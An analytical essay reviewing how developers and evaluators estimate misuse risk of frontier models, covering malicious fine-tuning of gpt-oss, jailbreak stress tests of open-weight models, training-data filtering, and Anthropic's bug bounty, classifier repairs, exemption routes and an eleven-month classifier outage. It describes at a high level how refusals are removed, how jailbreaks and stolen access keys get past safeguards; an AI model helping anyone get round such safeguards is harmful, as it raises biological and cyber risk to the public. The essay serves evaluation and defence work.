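Someone with a model's weights can remove its refusals and also train it to get better at a dangerous task, so removing the refusals alone doesn't reveal the worst it could do. OpenAI tried to measure this worst case before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that developers of earlier open-weight models had estimated harm from how often the released version refused unsafe requests, even though an attacker can change that version.

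They call their alternative "malicious fine-tuning". They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, who could collect specialist data but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. In that role, they first trained gpt-oss further until it refused almost no unsafe requests, without harming its general abilities. They then trained one version on biology problems, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking puzzles.

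The biology training made a large difference on some tests. On long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the approximate expert score of 20%. A developer who tested only the released model would have seen no sign of this capability. But the fine-tuned model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had built training data for that skill.

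OpenAI compared these results with its threshold for "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The company had already judged its closed model o3 to be below that level, so the researchers compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with a helpful-only version of o3. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four more tests run with SecureBio, the two models performed about equally on average.

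The researchers trained the hacking version on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, but it hardly improved, and o3 matched or beat it on every test. No model could complete an attack on any of five simulated networks without hints. Removing gpt-oss's refusals gained nothing because it had never refused the hacking tasks. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or mishandling its tools. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. That many attempts might suit someone searching for flaws in public code, but they would be conspicuous against a live system.

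OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with open-weight models that attackers could already download: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. In biology, the fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable, but some of its leads were within the margin of error. It scored about 3–5 points higher than DeepSeek's model on the SecureBio tests. Without fine-tuning or a browser, gpt-oss usually scored about the same as at least one of these models. OpenAI concluded that the release might add a little to the biological capability already available but wouldn't significantly advance the frontier. This conclusion contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

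### The trouble with comparing a model to its rivals

Wallace and colleagues raise the main objections to this comparison themselves. They didn't fine-tune the rival models or give them the same tools, so the comparison probably overstated gpt-oss's lead. That error makes OpenAI's conclusion more cautious. But it also means that nobody knew how dangerous the rivals could become, so finding gpt-oss only slightly more dangerous than them isn't very reassuring.

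Small increases in risk can also add up. Suppose each new open-weight model raises an attacker's chance of success by half a percentage point over the best one already available. Each release would pass a test of added risk, but after ten releases the attacker's chance would have risen by five points. Wallace and colleagues therefore want developers to consider absolute risk too.

OpenAI's case on absolute risk depends on its own judgement that o3 was below High. o3 may have been only slightly below that level, because a month before the release OpenAI had begun treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. The researchers also admit they may not have found the model's limits. Their training sets were small and their tools simple, and they didn't try putting back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

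These are good reasons to leave a wide safety margin, but they don't count against the method. Unlike measuring refusal rates, malicious fine-tuning tests what a capable attacker would do with the weights. The comparison with rivals is the weaker half of the argument, because it can show that one company's release makes little difference but not that the models already available are safe.

### What jailbreak tests add

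Most outside tests of open-weight models rely on prompts alone. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reported on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then one of the most capable open-weight models. The model blocked every plain request for help with weapons of mass destruction, hacking or terrorism. Under three kinds of jailbreak, it gave harmful answers 98–100% of the time in every domain and kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

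The easiest of the three attacks took about 15 minutes. It was a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged on the new model. The other two took the researchers 45 and 150 minutes. FAR.AI describes all three as within reach of low-skill attackers. That is clearly true of the first, but a beginner might take longer than these professionals did on the other two.

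FAR.AI ran these tests through DeepSeek's official service, where the company could have added classifiers or blocked a jailbreak that was already public. So the result is evidence about how well DeepSeek protects its own service. Two of the closed models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* withstood every attack that FAR.AI tried. DeepSeek could still fix its service, but it can't fix the copies that people have downloaded.

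According to FAR.AI's written summary of the December 2025 talk by Davies, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Davies gave no such number in the talk itself and said only that there had been "much, much less progress" when attackers can change the weights. If the figure is a ratio of expert working times, like the others in the talk, an attack that takes an expert five hours on a closed model would take 20 minutes on an open one. But the ratio depends on which closed model is used for comparison, since UK AISI found that the least protected closed systems were compromised about as quickly as open ones.

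Most users may not need even 20 minutes, because only one person has to remove a model's refusals and publish the altered copy for everyone else to download. Wallace and colleagues note that people had already published "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models.

### American tests of Chinese models

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek's most secure model, the open-weight R1-0528, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak. American reference models responded to 8%.

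That difference matters a lot to anyone using the models as their developers supply them, but much less to an attacker who is willing to alter a model. One of the American models evaluated was gpt-oss. However well it withstood the jailbreak, OpenAI had already shown that further training could remove its refusals.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports more mixed results for a newer Chinese model, which was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out that June. CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks and used the most effective one for each model. Even then, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 malicious hacking requests, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. In biology, it answered more sensitive questions than the American models but fewer than other Chinese models. These results don't quite fit the view in Just Security, an online journal, that the safeguards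 of Chinese models are "consistently weak".

GLM-5.2 did much worse on practical tasks. CAISI gave it ten tasks that required developing working exploits for known security holes, without giving an openly malicious reason, and it never refused. Its safeguards seem to respond more to how a request sounds than to the task itself.

Part of the gap between the two countries' models comes from comparing open models with closed ones. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without extra filters, as someone who had downloaded it would, but tested the American models with their developers' classifiers switched on. This is a fair comparison of what attackers face, but not of how well each company trained its model to refuse. CAISI also calls its results a lower bound, because users can remove an open-weight model's refusals. It tested GLM-5.2's safeguards by default and under attack, but did not test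 any version with the refusals removed.

That omission may not matter much for hacking, because recent open-weight models rarely refuse to help with it. UK AISI's July tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro were "largely unimpeded by safeguards". When DeepSeek's model occasionally declined a task, the testers asked again.

Later that month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that safeguards didn't stop Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 from attempting offensive operations either. The Chinese company planned to publish the model's weights within days. Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on an undefended simulated network in one of ten attempts, as GPT-5.5 had that spring. On average it got to step 17, whereas the strongest American models got past step 28.

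Open-weight models are not far behind closed ones. UK AISI estimates that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro match the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI (2026) puts DeepSeek-V4-Pro about eight months behind across a wider range of subjects. Within a year, attackers may be able to use open models to do whatever closed models can do today, without the good classifiers that guard closed models. Open models can also be cheaper to run. One full attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

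### Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk report

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), by Liu, Yu and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory, is one of the broadest risk assessments from China. It covers 13 models, seven of them open-weight, and scores each type of risk with its own tests. For hacking, the models try to solve competition puzzles and break into simulated systems. For manipulation, the researchers measure how far a model shifts the opinions of people or other models.

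The models on their list are the versions that developers released, such as Kimi-K2-Instruct and GPT-5.2. The hacking tests measure what those versions can do when told to attack a system, with whatever refusal training they still have. Two of the framework's tests, on hazardous biology and chemistry, cover both how much a model knows and how readily it refuses. Bowen and colleagues wanted separate measurements because a single score couldn't distinguish a lack of knowledge from refusal. In an open-weight model, only a lack of knowledge offers lasting protection, because users can remove the refusal training.

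Liu and colleagues updated five areas of risk in the February 2026 edition, but not biology and chemistry. They also measured the effect of some countermeasures. One training method reduced opinion shifts by up to 62% compared with no mitigation. It makes models harder to manipulate, but doesn't stop people from misusing them. For the seven open-weight models, the most useful addition would be a worst-case test like OpenAI's.

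The report's hacking results also became outdated quickly. Its tests ended in January 2026, when models could solve easy and medium puzzles but consistently failed those that needed long-range planning. Kimi K3 completed its 32-step attack six months later.

### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data

If users can remove every safeguard added after training, a developer might try to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for this in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training set.

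The filtered models had much less knowledge of the removed subject and performed as well as unfiltered models on other subjects. The researchers then tried to undo the filtering by fine-tuning the models on the missing material. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred training steps, but the filtered models substantially resisted the attack for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (fragments of text). That was more than ten times better than the other safeguards they tested.

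Other researchers have found that filtering can be more precise and may work better as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered models were about as good at medicine as unfiltered models trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power.

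The evidence against filtering training data mostly concerns how much it costs to undo. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested specialist biology models, which developers usually release with open weights. They removed viral proteins from the training data, and the filter worked. As the models got larger, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. However, fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost ability for about $80 of computing, even in the largest model.

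Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning is a serious barrier compared with earlier safeguards, but the cost is trivial next to the million-dollar budget that OpenAI imagined for its attacker. The estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable data and knows how to fine-tune a model. Those requirements are probably a bigger obstacle than the price, but once one skilled person published a restored copy, others could use it without meeting them.

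The newest proposal, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), tries to make it harder for attackers to restore dangerous knowledge by suppressing it during training as well as filtering it from the data. Glarou and Jaggi removed medical documents from the training data and, at regular intervals during training, used some of them to make the model worse at medicine. In their largest model, with about a billion parameters, an attacker needed 20 times as much fine-tuning to recover the lost ability as with filtering alone. General ability suffered little. The attacker still needed only about two million tokens, roughly 0.01% of what the model had seen in training.

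Filtering a model's training data also doesn't stop the model from using information it can look up. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, as it would with a search tool. None of the defences they tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied information. OpenAI likewise attributes most of gpt-oss's gains in biology to removing refusals and letting the model use a browser. Filtering should therefore help most with knowledge that is hard to find online.

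gpt-oss itself offers a discouraging example. OpenAI had filtered its training data for hazardous material and roughly halved the amount of data from several biology sources. Yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI hadn't cut in this way. Halving is much milder than the near-complete removal in *Deep Ignorance*, so this is stronger evidence against half-measures than against filtering in general. Wallace and colleagues also see a hopeful side, since an attacker who restored the missing data might not gain much either.

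Hacking would be harder to filter out of training data than biology. gpt-oss failed at hacking mainly because it planned poorly and used tools badly, so the skills it lacked are largely ones that any good programming assistant needs. Even for subjects that are easier to isolate, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of high costs, filtering errors and lower data quality. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats resistance to harmful fine-tuning as an unsolved problem.

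Filtering training data is still worth doing, because an attacker then has to find data and train the model, which is much more work than removing refusals. But a developer should rate a filtered model by its score after someone has spent a few hundred dollars teaching it what the filter removed, not by its score on the day of release.

It is unclear whether that price would be much higher for a frontier model. Larger protein models needed more computing to regain the lost ability. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the amount of text needed to undo ordinary filtering fell slightly as models grew, but the amount needed to undo their own method rose fivefold. The largest model in any of these filtering experiments had 6.9 billion parameters, while Kimi K2 has about a trillion.

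## How Anthropic rates the risk of biological weapons when jailbreaks are expected

The developer of a closed model can put classifiers between an attacker and the model, so it can argue that a dangerous model is safe to offer even though someone will eventually jailbreak it. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) makes such an argument in detail. Anthropic accepted that its best models might help a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon, but rated their contribution to the risk of catastrophe "very low but not negligible".

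In August, Anthropic changed the rating to "low" after discovering that about 50,000 contractors had been using its models for eleven months without the biological classifiers. The February argument about jailbreaks is broadly reasonable, although two of its assumptions are weak. Its biggest fault was taking for granted that the classifiers were switched on.

### What the models could do without safeguards

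The rating concerns individuals and small groups with little money or training. Anthropic prioritizes diseases that could start a pandemic. It thinks an attacker would need many smaller chemical attacks to do comparable damage, which would give the authorities chances to notice.

Anthropic gives its stronger models AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which include classifiers and tighter security for the weights. These models include Claude Opus 4.6, the company's most capable model that February. Weaker models, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, have ASL-2 protections, which are mostly refusal training and ways to report problems.

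The best-known evidence about these models' abilities comes from a trial in which participants had two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had only the internet, while others could use Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, a consultancy, graded the plans. The control group scored 25%, the Claude Sonnet 4 group 42%, and the Claude Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic reports these results as an uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4, both below its threshold of 2.8 times for requiring ASL-3 protections.

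Opus 4's uplift was below the threshold, but its score has a margin of 13 percentage points either way. If the control score is held at 25%, the uplift could be from 2.0 to 3.0 times, a range that includes the threshold. The same calculation for Sonnet 4 gives at most 2.1 times. The trial therefore gave Anthropic fair grounds to conclude that Sonnet 4 didn't need stronger protections, but not to conclude the same for Opus 4, and the company applied them only to Opus 4.

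Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience also questioned the models over three days. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of the process but still made critical errors that would prevent many people from succeeding. Every participant in the planning trial also made critical mistakes.

Anthropic didn't repeat either exercise with Opus 4.6. It saves the expensive planning trial for models that might qualify for the weaker protections, and gives ASL-3 protections to any model at least as capable as Opus 4. The 2.53 figure therefore describes a model from May 2025. Opus 4.6 probably gives more help than that model did. It beat human experts on all four laboratory-skills tests Anthropic used, and scored 48% on a virology test on which experts average 22%.

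Anthropic acknowledges that these scores reveal little about real attacks. It doesn't know how skilled the attackers would be, and experts disagree about how much an attacker's success depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill needed to turn written instructions into laboratory results. Its testers also have to use stand-ins for the dangerous tasks.

A ratio of plan scores also doesn't show whether AI has enabled someone to do what they couldn't do before. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August edition, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that this is a greater concern than ordinary acceleration, since AI will speed up nearly all mental work. A novice whose plan score rises from 25% to 63% may still be unable to make anything, while a small further improvement could remove the last obstacle.

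Anthropic's risk rating for the weaker group of models depends entirely on their lack of ability. It believes they would add little risk even if an attacker had full access. That is the right kind of argument for a model without classifiers, but the margin may be thin. Haiku 4.5 scored 0.76 on one long virology task, against a threshold of 0.8. Anthropic says it can't rule out dangerous ability in the stronger group, so their rating depends almost entirely on the safeguards.

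### The argument from rare jailbreaks

Anthropic doesn't claim that nobody can jailbreak its models. Its case for the stronger models has roughly these steps:

1. Making a biological weapon takes months, and a person without expertise would need dozens of answers during that time.
2. That person would therefore need a jailbreak that works across the whole subject and leaves the answers accurate and detailed. Anthropic calls this a "highly effective universal jailbreak".
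3. The easiest way to get one would be to find it in public, but none seems to have been publicly available for the classifier-protected models since May 2025.
4. The jailbreaks that testers find privately mostly make the model less capable, and Anthropic fixes them.
5. Other ways of getting prolonged help, such as buying a jailbreak or stealing the model, are unlikely to succeed.

If all of this is true, a few successful jailbreaks a year don't necessarily mean much risk. The argument is weaker if a short conversation is enough, if effective jailbreaks spread undetected, or if there is a route Anthropic didn't think of.

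### Does an attacker need months of help?

Anthropic first made this argument in its 2025 safeguards report, after consulting Deloitte, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and a workshop organised by an industry group. It reasoned that someone with weeks or months for a project would gain much more from continuing advice than from one conversation. This is plausible, because experiments go wrong in ways nobody can predict at the start, but it is a judgement. Anthropic cites no experiment that compares the two kinds of help.

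Anthropic concedes that a novice could possibly get a detailed plan in a single session, and if so, the novice would not need a universal jailbreak. A method that works 90% of the time would get an attacker through three questions in a row 73% of the time, but through thirty in a row only about 4% of the time.

Anthropic's own planning trial also tested fairly brief help. Participants had two days, and those with Opus 4 wrote much better plans than those without it. Every plan still contained mistakes, which supports Anthropic's assumption that an attacker would need help more than once, since someone following a flawed plan would have to come back for more advice. But a stronger model should make fewer mistakes and fit more of the necessary help into one conversation, so the assumption gets weaker with each generation.

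Mowshowitz also objects that an attacker may already be able to do most of the work and be stuck on only one or two steps, so a single good answer could make a large difference. Anthropic argued in August that the models' poor strategic judgement makes a single conversation unlikely to provide much help. Mowshowitz replies that the attacker may be missing a particular fact or technique, not a strategy. This seems right for people with some training, but Anthropic's assumption is more convincing for a complete beginner, who would be stuck in many places.

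Anthropic has two fallbacks in case brief help is enough for an attacker. Its classifiers are meant to block short requests as well as long projects. This is a real protection, though nobody has shown that it would reliably stop someone who needs only one answer. Many jailbreaks also seemed, in limited testing, to damage the model's abilities, but this fallback was already doubtful, and it soon became more so.

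### The loss of ability as a safety margin

In its February argument, Anthropic repeatedly uses the claim that jailbreaks make models worse. The claim is a fallback for the case of brief help. Anthropic also gives it as a reason to worry less about the jailbreaks that testers had reported, and to think that an attacker who found a private jailbreak would get poor answers. Each time, Anthropic says its testing was limited, and it redacted some of the supporting material for public safety.

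Three months later, Anthropic's own researchers advised developers not to rely on this effect. Outsiders couldn't have spotted the problem from the redacted version.

Most of the argument holds without this claim, because how well jailbreaks work matters less if good ones are rare and Anthropic fixes them quickly. Private jailbreaks are the exception. Anthropic knew that some existed and had been slow to fix them, so their poor quality was an important part of the reassurance.

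### How much the search for jailbreaks can reveal

Anthropic's evidence that good jailbreaks are rare comes mainly from a bug bounty, outside red-teaming, and contractors who search public and criminal forums.

The bounty pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, up from $26,000 in May 2025. Anthropic had calculated that the earlier maximum worked out to about $520 an hour for a skilled hacker who spent 50 hours on the task, and the new one works out to $900. Approved hackers sign a non-disclosure agreement, get free access to a test version and try to extract informative answers to eight harmful biology questions. Partial successes earn smaller payments, which helps keep people involved. On average, more than 100 hackers have been active each month since the programme began.

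The bounty is a serious effort, and it found jailbreaks that Anthropic could then fix. But people who want to use a jailbreak, or sell it to someone who does, have little reason to report it. Anthropic recognises this and looks for signs that black-market prices have overtaken its bounty payments. The bounty also misses jailbreaks that better-equipped attackers find. The automated attacker that Anthropic tested in October matched or beat the best bounty submissions within two days, and Mowshowitz observes that the UK AI Security Institute seems much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. Even the institute is unlikely to be near the limit of what is possible.

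Earlier red-teaming has a similar limitation. In one study described in the 2025 safeguards report, 405 invited people spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking an early set of classifiers, and none found a universal jailbreak that gave answers roughly as detailed as an unguarded model's. They averaged only about seven hours each. In the later public challenge, the fastest person to get through all eight questions needed an estimated 33 hours, so most of the 405 may have stopped long before they had a realistic chance.

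A real attacker would be at a large disadvantage, though, because they would not have the automated grader that scored participants' answers in the public challenge. On the sixth question, everyone who succeeded needed at least 40 rounds of this feedback. Without it, an attacker would often be unable to tell a good answer from a wrong one stated confidently.

In February, Anthropic wrote that it was aware of no publicly known universal jailbreak for its protected models since May 2025. It counted a jailbreak as publicly known if a person could easily find it by searching the internet for a term like "jailbreak", so a method that circulated only in a private chat group wouldn't count. The company's contractors had found no universal jailbreaks in the private spaces they tried to enter, but Anthropic admits that they may have failed to get into the right ones.

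Anthropic's decision to rely less on offline monitoring makes this silence harder to interpret. In 2025 it had described such monitoring as a way to discover jailbreaks in actual use. Bounties and forum searches find only what people choose to report or post, while stored traffic could reveal an attacker who tells nobody. Giving monitoring a lower priority may still have been a fair choice about where to direct effort.

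### How quickly Anthropic repairs its classifiers

In 2025, Anthropic expected that it could often fix a jailbreak within one to ten days by adjusting the classifiers. Jailbreaks that exposed a deeper weakness might take weeks or months to fix. It estimated that a highly effective public jailbreak would be available on no more than 10 to 20 percent of days.

This target is less strict than it sounds, because it would allow a working jailbreak on 18 to 36 days of a six-month project. An attacker could ask dozens of questions on any one of those days and save the answers. Losing access on the other days would be a nuisance, because the attacker couldn't get advice when an experiment failed, but it might not stop the project.

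Anthropic found no public jailbreaks in the six months or more before its February report, which was better than the target. It had fixed all but the most recent of the privately found jailbreaks, but the fixes took longer than expected, and it promised to return to the subject in its next report. Slow fixes matter most if an attacker independently finds the same weakness. Anthropic reasonably argues that many jailbreaks exploit overlapping weaknesses, so one fix may also stop jailbreaks nobody has reported. But the overlap also makes it more likely that two people will find the same attack.

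### Routes that don't depend on a public jailbreak

Anthropic also considers other ways to get prolonged help. It redacted one of them entirely. The rest are as follows:

| Route | Why Anthropic thinks it unlikely |
|---|---|
| Finding a private universal jailbreak | Extensive red-teaming has turned up only a limited number, and most seem to damage the model's abilities |
| Buying one | The seller would have to avoid every buyer who might report it for the bounty, and the purchase could expose the attacker |
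| Misusing a customer's exemption from the classifiers | Anthropic vets these customers, monitors their use and searches for leaked credentials |
| Stealing the weights | Security should stop most attackers, though not necessarily sophisticated insiders or groups with state backing |
| Using a copy that someone else stole | The thief would have to make it widely available without Anthropic noticing and acting |
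| Asking questions that seem harmless | The classifiers are designed to limit this tactic |

The first row needs revision. The UK AI Security Institute published an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks the same month. The technique barely reduced the model's ability, and its existence makes the fact that our testers found few universal jailbreaks weaker evidence that few exist.

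Exemptions, which Anthropic grants for legitimate work that its classifiers would block, are harder to assess. One large life-sciences company could have up to 10,000 exempt users, and a few hundred other people also had exemptions. Anthropic was also willing to offer unfiltered access to US government users on secret and top-secret networks, with no fixed limit on how many. Millions of Americans hold the necessary clearances, though they also need access to the networks.

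Anthropic tightened its procedures for exemptions in November 2025. At large organisations, it now exempts only the individual employees who need it, instead of the whole organisation, and it considers whether a customer's work could substantially increase the risk of harm. It expects to grant more exemptions and calls misuse of them unlikely but "not implausible", which seems fair. With 10,000 exempt users, the chance that at least one loses a password or has bad intentions isn't small, but an attacker would have to be that user or find them.

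### Marginal and absolute risk

Anthropic rates both marginal and absolute risk as "very low but not negligible." It defines marginal risk as the risk its own systems add to the risk from other developers' systems, and absolute risk as the risk the whole industry would create if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's.

To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack would be 1.00% without modern AI. Other companies' models raise it to 1.50%, and Anthropic's raise it to 1.51%. Anthropic's marginal risk is then 0.01 percentage points. If every company adopted Anthropic's models and safeguards, the chance might be 1.05%, which makes the absolute risk 0.05 points. Neither measure gives the total extra danger the public faces from AI, which is 0.51 points.

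Used alone, marginal risk makes a company's contribution look small whenever a rival offers similar help with poor safeguards, however careless the company itself is. Absolute risk corrects for this because a company cannot lower it by pointing to a worse competitor. Most of the February evidence concerns Anthropic's own models and classifiers, so it bears mainly on absolute risk. If that evidence were good enough, the claim about marginal risk would follow fairly easily.

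The distinction also affects what Anthropic promises. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, explains that earlier versions committed the company to keep absolute risk acceptable whatever its competitors did. The current version separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic's reason is that if careful developers paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world could become less safe.

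For known weapons, the change has less effect than this might suggest, because Anthropic still plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections regardless of what others do. It recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, including a strong case that attackers can't reliably keep jailbreaking the model. In February the company said it met this standard, but it was judging its own argument. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that the risk reports still depend largely on self-reporting. The AI policy researchers at GovAI also worry that other companies will use the new policy as an excuse to weaken their commitments.

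In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic measured added harm against a world in which attackers had only the tools available in 2023. Without a fixed baseline like this, each new model could look harmless because the previous one had already raised the risk. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with rival open-weight models had this problem.

### Eleven months without the classifiers

Anthropic published its second *Risk Report* (2026) on 14 August. According to The Next Web, the company disclosed that its biological classifiers had never run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges.

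The cause was a software flag meant for internal use, which turned off both blocking and the logging that would have sent suspicious conversations for review. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of those vendors couldn't have screened out even the poorly resourced attackers in Anthropic's threat model. Anthropic thinks such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, for example as a red-teamer.

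These contractors outnumbered the known exempt users outside government by nearly five to one. The models' ordinary refusals may still have applied to them, but widely known jailbreaks can defeat those refusals. A contractor therefore didn't need the rare kind of jailbreak that the whole February argument focused on.

In a footnote to the February report, Anthropic said it would treat any period when its output classifiers were down as similar to, but worse than, a period when a universal jailbreak was available. It expected such events to be rare, but one was in progress when it wrote this. People on those platforms were without the classifiers every day, while Anthropic's target for public jailbreaks was no more than one day in five to ten.

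The company regularly sent identical test prompts through Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own service to confirm that the classifiers blocked the same material on each. These tests wouldn't reveal a flag that switched off the classifiers on the feedback platforms, which the company hadn't thought of as a place where misuse could happen.

### Did anyone misuse the gap?

After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search for harmful biological content in everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same systems, and 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 from the red-teaming group. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a few conversations might have had both harmless and harmful uses.

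This is fairly good evidence that no contractor openly asked for help with a weapon. It is weaker evidence that there was no careful attacker, who might have asked questions that each looked innocent. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That reason, like the February rating, depends on the assumption that an attacker needs prolonged help.

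The same platforms had a second failure. In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key for models outside their assigned work. They had access for several weeks, including about two weeks with Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without biological classifiers that could block an answer. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. Mowshowitz thinks the key was unlikely to be used for a biological attack, and would have worried more about someone copying the model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

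Anthropic now says that its February rating should have been "low" instead of "very low". The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) calls this a quiet retroactive downgrade. The current rating for known biological weapons is "low, but not negligible", even though the company has closed the gap. Anthropic explains that finding one such gap makes it more likely that others exist.

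### Why a good jailbreak test couldn't have found it

The bounty participants were attacking working classifiers. Even if they had found no universal jailbreak in a year, their results would have provided no evidence about traffic that never reached a classifier. Attack tests measure how strong a safeguard is where it operates, so a company must separately establish that it operates everywhere it should.

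In the invented example of residual risk, 100 attempts a year led to 0.045 extra successful attacks. Suppose 2% of those attackers could instead get work with a careless vendor. They would get the model's full two-percentage-point increase in their chance of success, because they wouldn't need a jailbreak that weakens the model and, with logging off, would almost certainly go unnoticed. This route would add 100 × 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04, attacks a year, nearly doubling the total to about 0.084.

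Anthropic's real numbers could be much lower, particularly because an attacker would have had to know or guess that the filters were off. But the example shows why the company was right to correct the February rating even though it found no misuse. A rating describes the chance of harm, and that chance was higher than Anthropic had believed.

The correction also shows how much "very low" depended on things nobody had checked. How many unknown failures a rating should allow for is not obvious. Nuclear operators and airlines can estimate some failure rates from long records, but Anthropic's classifiers had been in use for less than a year when it made its first rating. A wide margin was therefore appropriate, and the move from "very low" to "low" is modest. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of the August report, accepts the new biological rating as reasonable for now. He also argues that a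 claim to have got round the classifiers should often be taken literally, to mean that they weren't in the way at all.

Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the failure, which it says it did partly to prompt other developers to look for similar gaps. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable. Other companies' classifiers may cover all their traffic, or nobody may have looked, so this evidence alone doesn't show that Anthropic is less careful.

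### Who has checked the ratings?

No independent reviewer seems to have published an assessment of the weapons section in either report. METR reviewed other parts, including Anthropic's February claim that the risk from AI doing research by itself was very low. METR had access to some private material and concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support that claim.

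In their review for August, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) covered misalignment, the risk of models acting against their developer's wishes. They describe their review, also for METR, as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication or redacted their text, though it made no redactions. Anthropic also published a review written by one of its own Claude models, but that too concerned misalignment.

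Since April 2026, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, to request outside reviews of risk reports. The Trust hadn't requested one for August. The UK AI Security Institute's attacks on Anthropic's classifiers are valuable tests of a safeguard, but they don't assess whether the company's whole argument supports its rating. A reviewer of the February weapons section could have questioned the reliance on lost ability and asked for a list of every route to the models. That might not have exposed the gap, since Anthropic itself hadn't thought to include the feedback platforms.

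The ratings would be hard to review even with full access, because Anthropic gives no numerical meaning to "very low" or "low". Mowshowitz complains that without strict definitions, the choice between them is partly a matter of feel. The lack of definitions matters because a risk that many people would call very low could still have an expected cost that many would consider unacceptable. Anthropic cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion. If a company's models added a one-in-10,000 chance each year of a comparable disaster, the expected cost would be $1.6 billion a year in the United States alone.

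### Novel weapons and the rating for Mythos 5.2

Anthropic separately assesses novel weapons, which are agents designed to be worse than anything known. The likely attackers are expert-backed teams with millions of dollars. In February it rated this risk "low" with "substantial uncertainty", which was higher than its rating for known weapons at the time. The only protection it listed was continued monitoring of the models' abilities, so the rating depended on Opus 4.6 being too weak to help such teams much.

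The tests gave some support for that view. Experts with doctorates used the model to write protocols for reconstructing a difficult virus, and these averaged 5.6 critical failures. Anthropic considered 1.8 or more enough to rule out the higher level of danger. The model looked stronger on other tests. For example, it scored 0.60 on questions about creative biological engineering, compared with 0.14 for people with doctorates.

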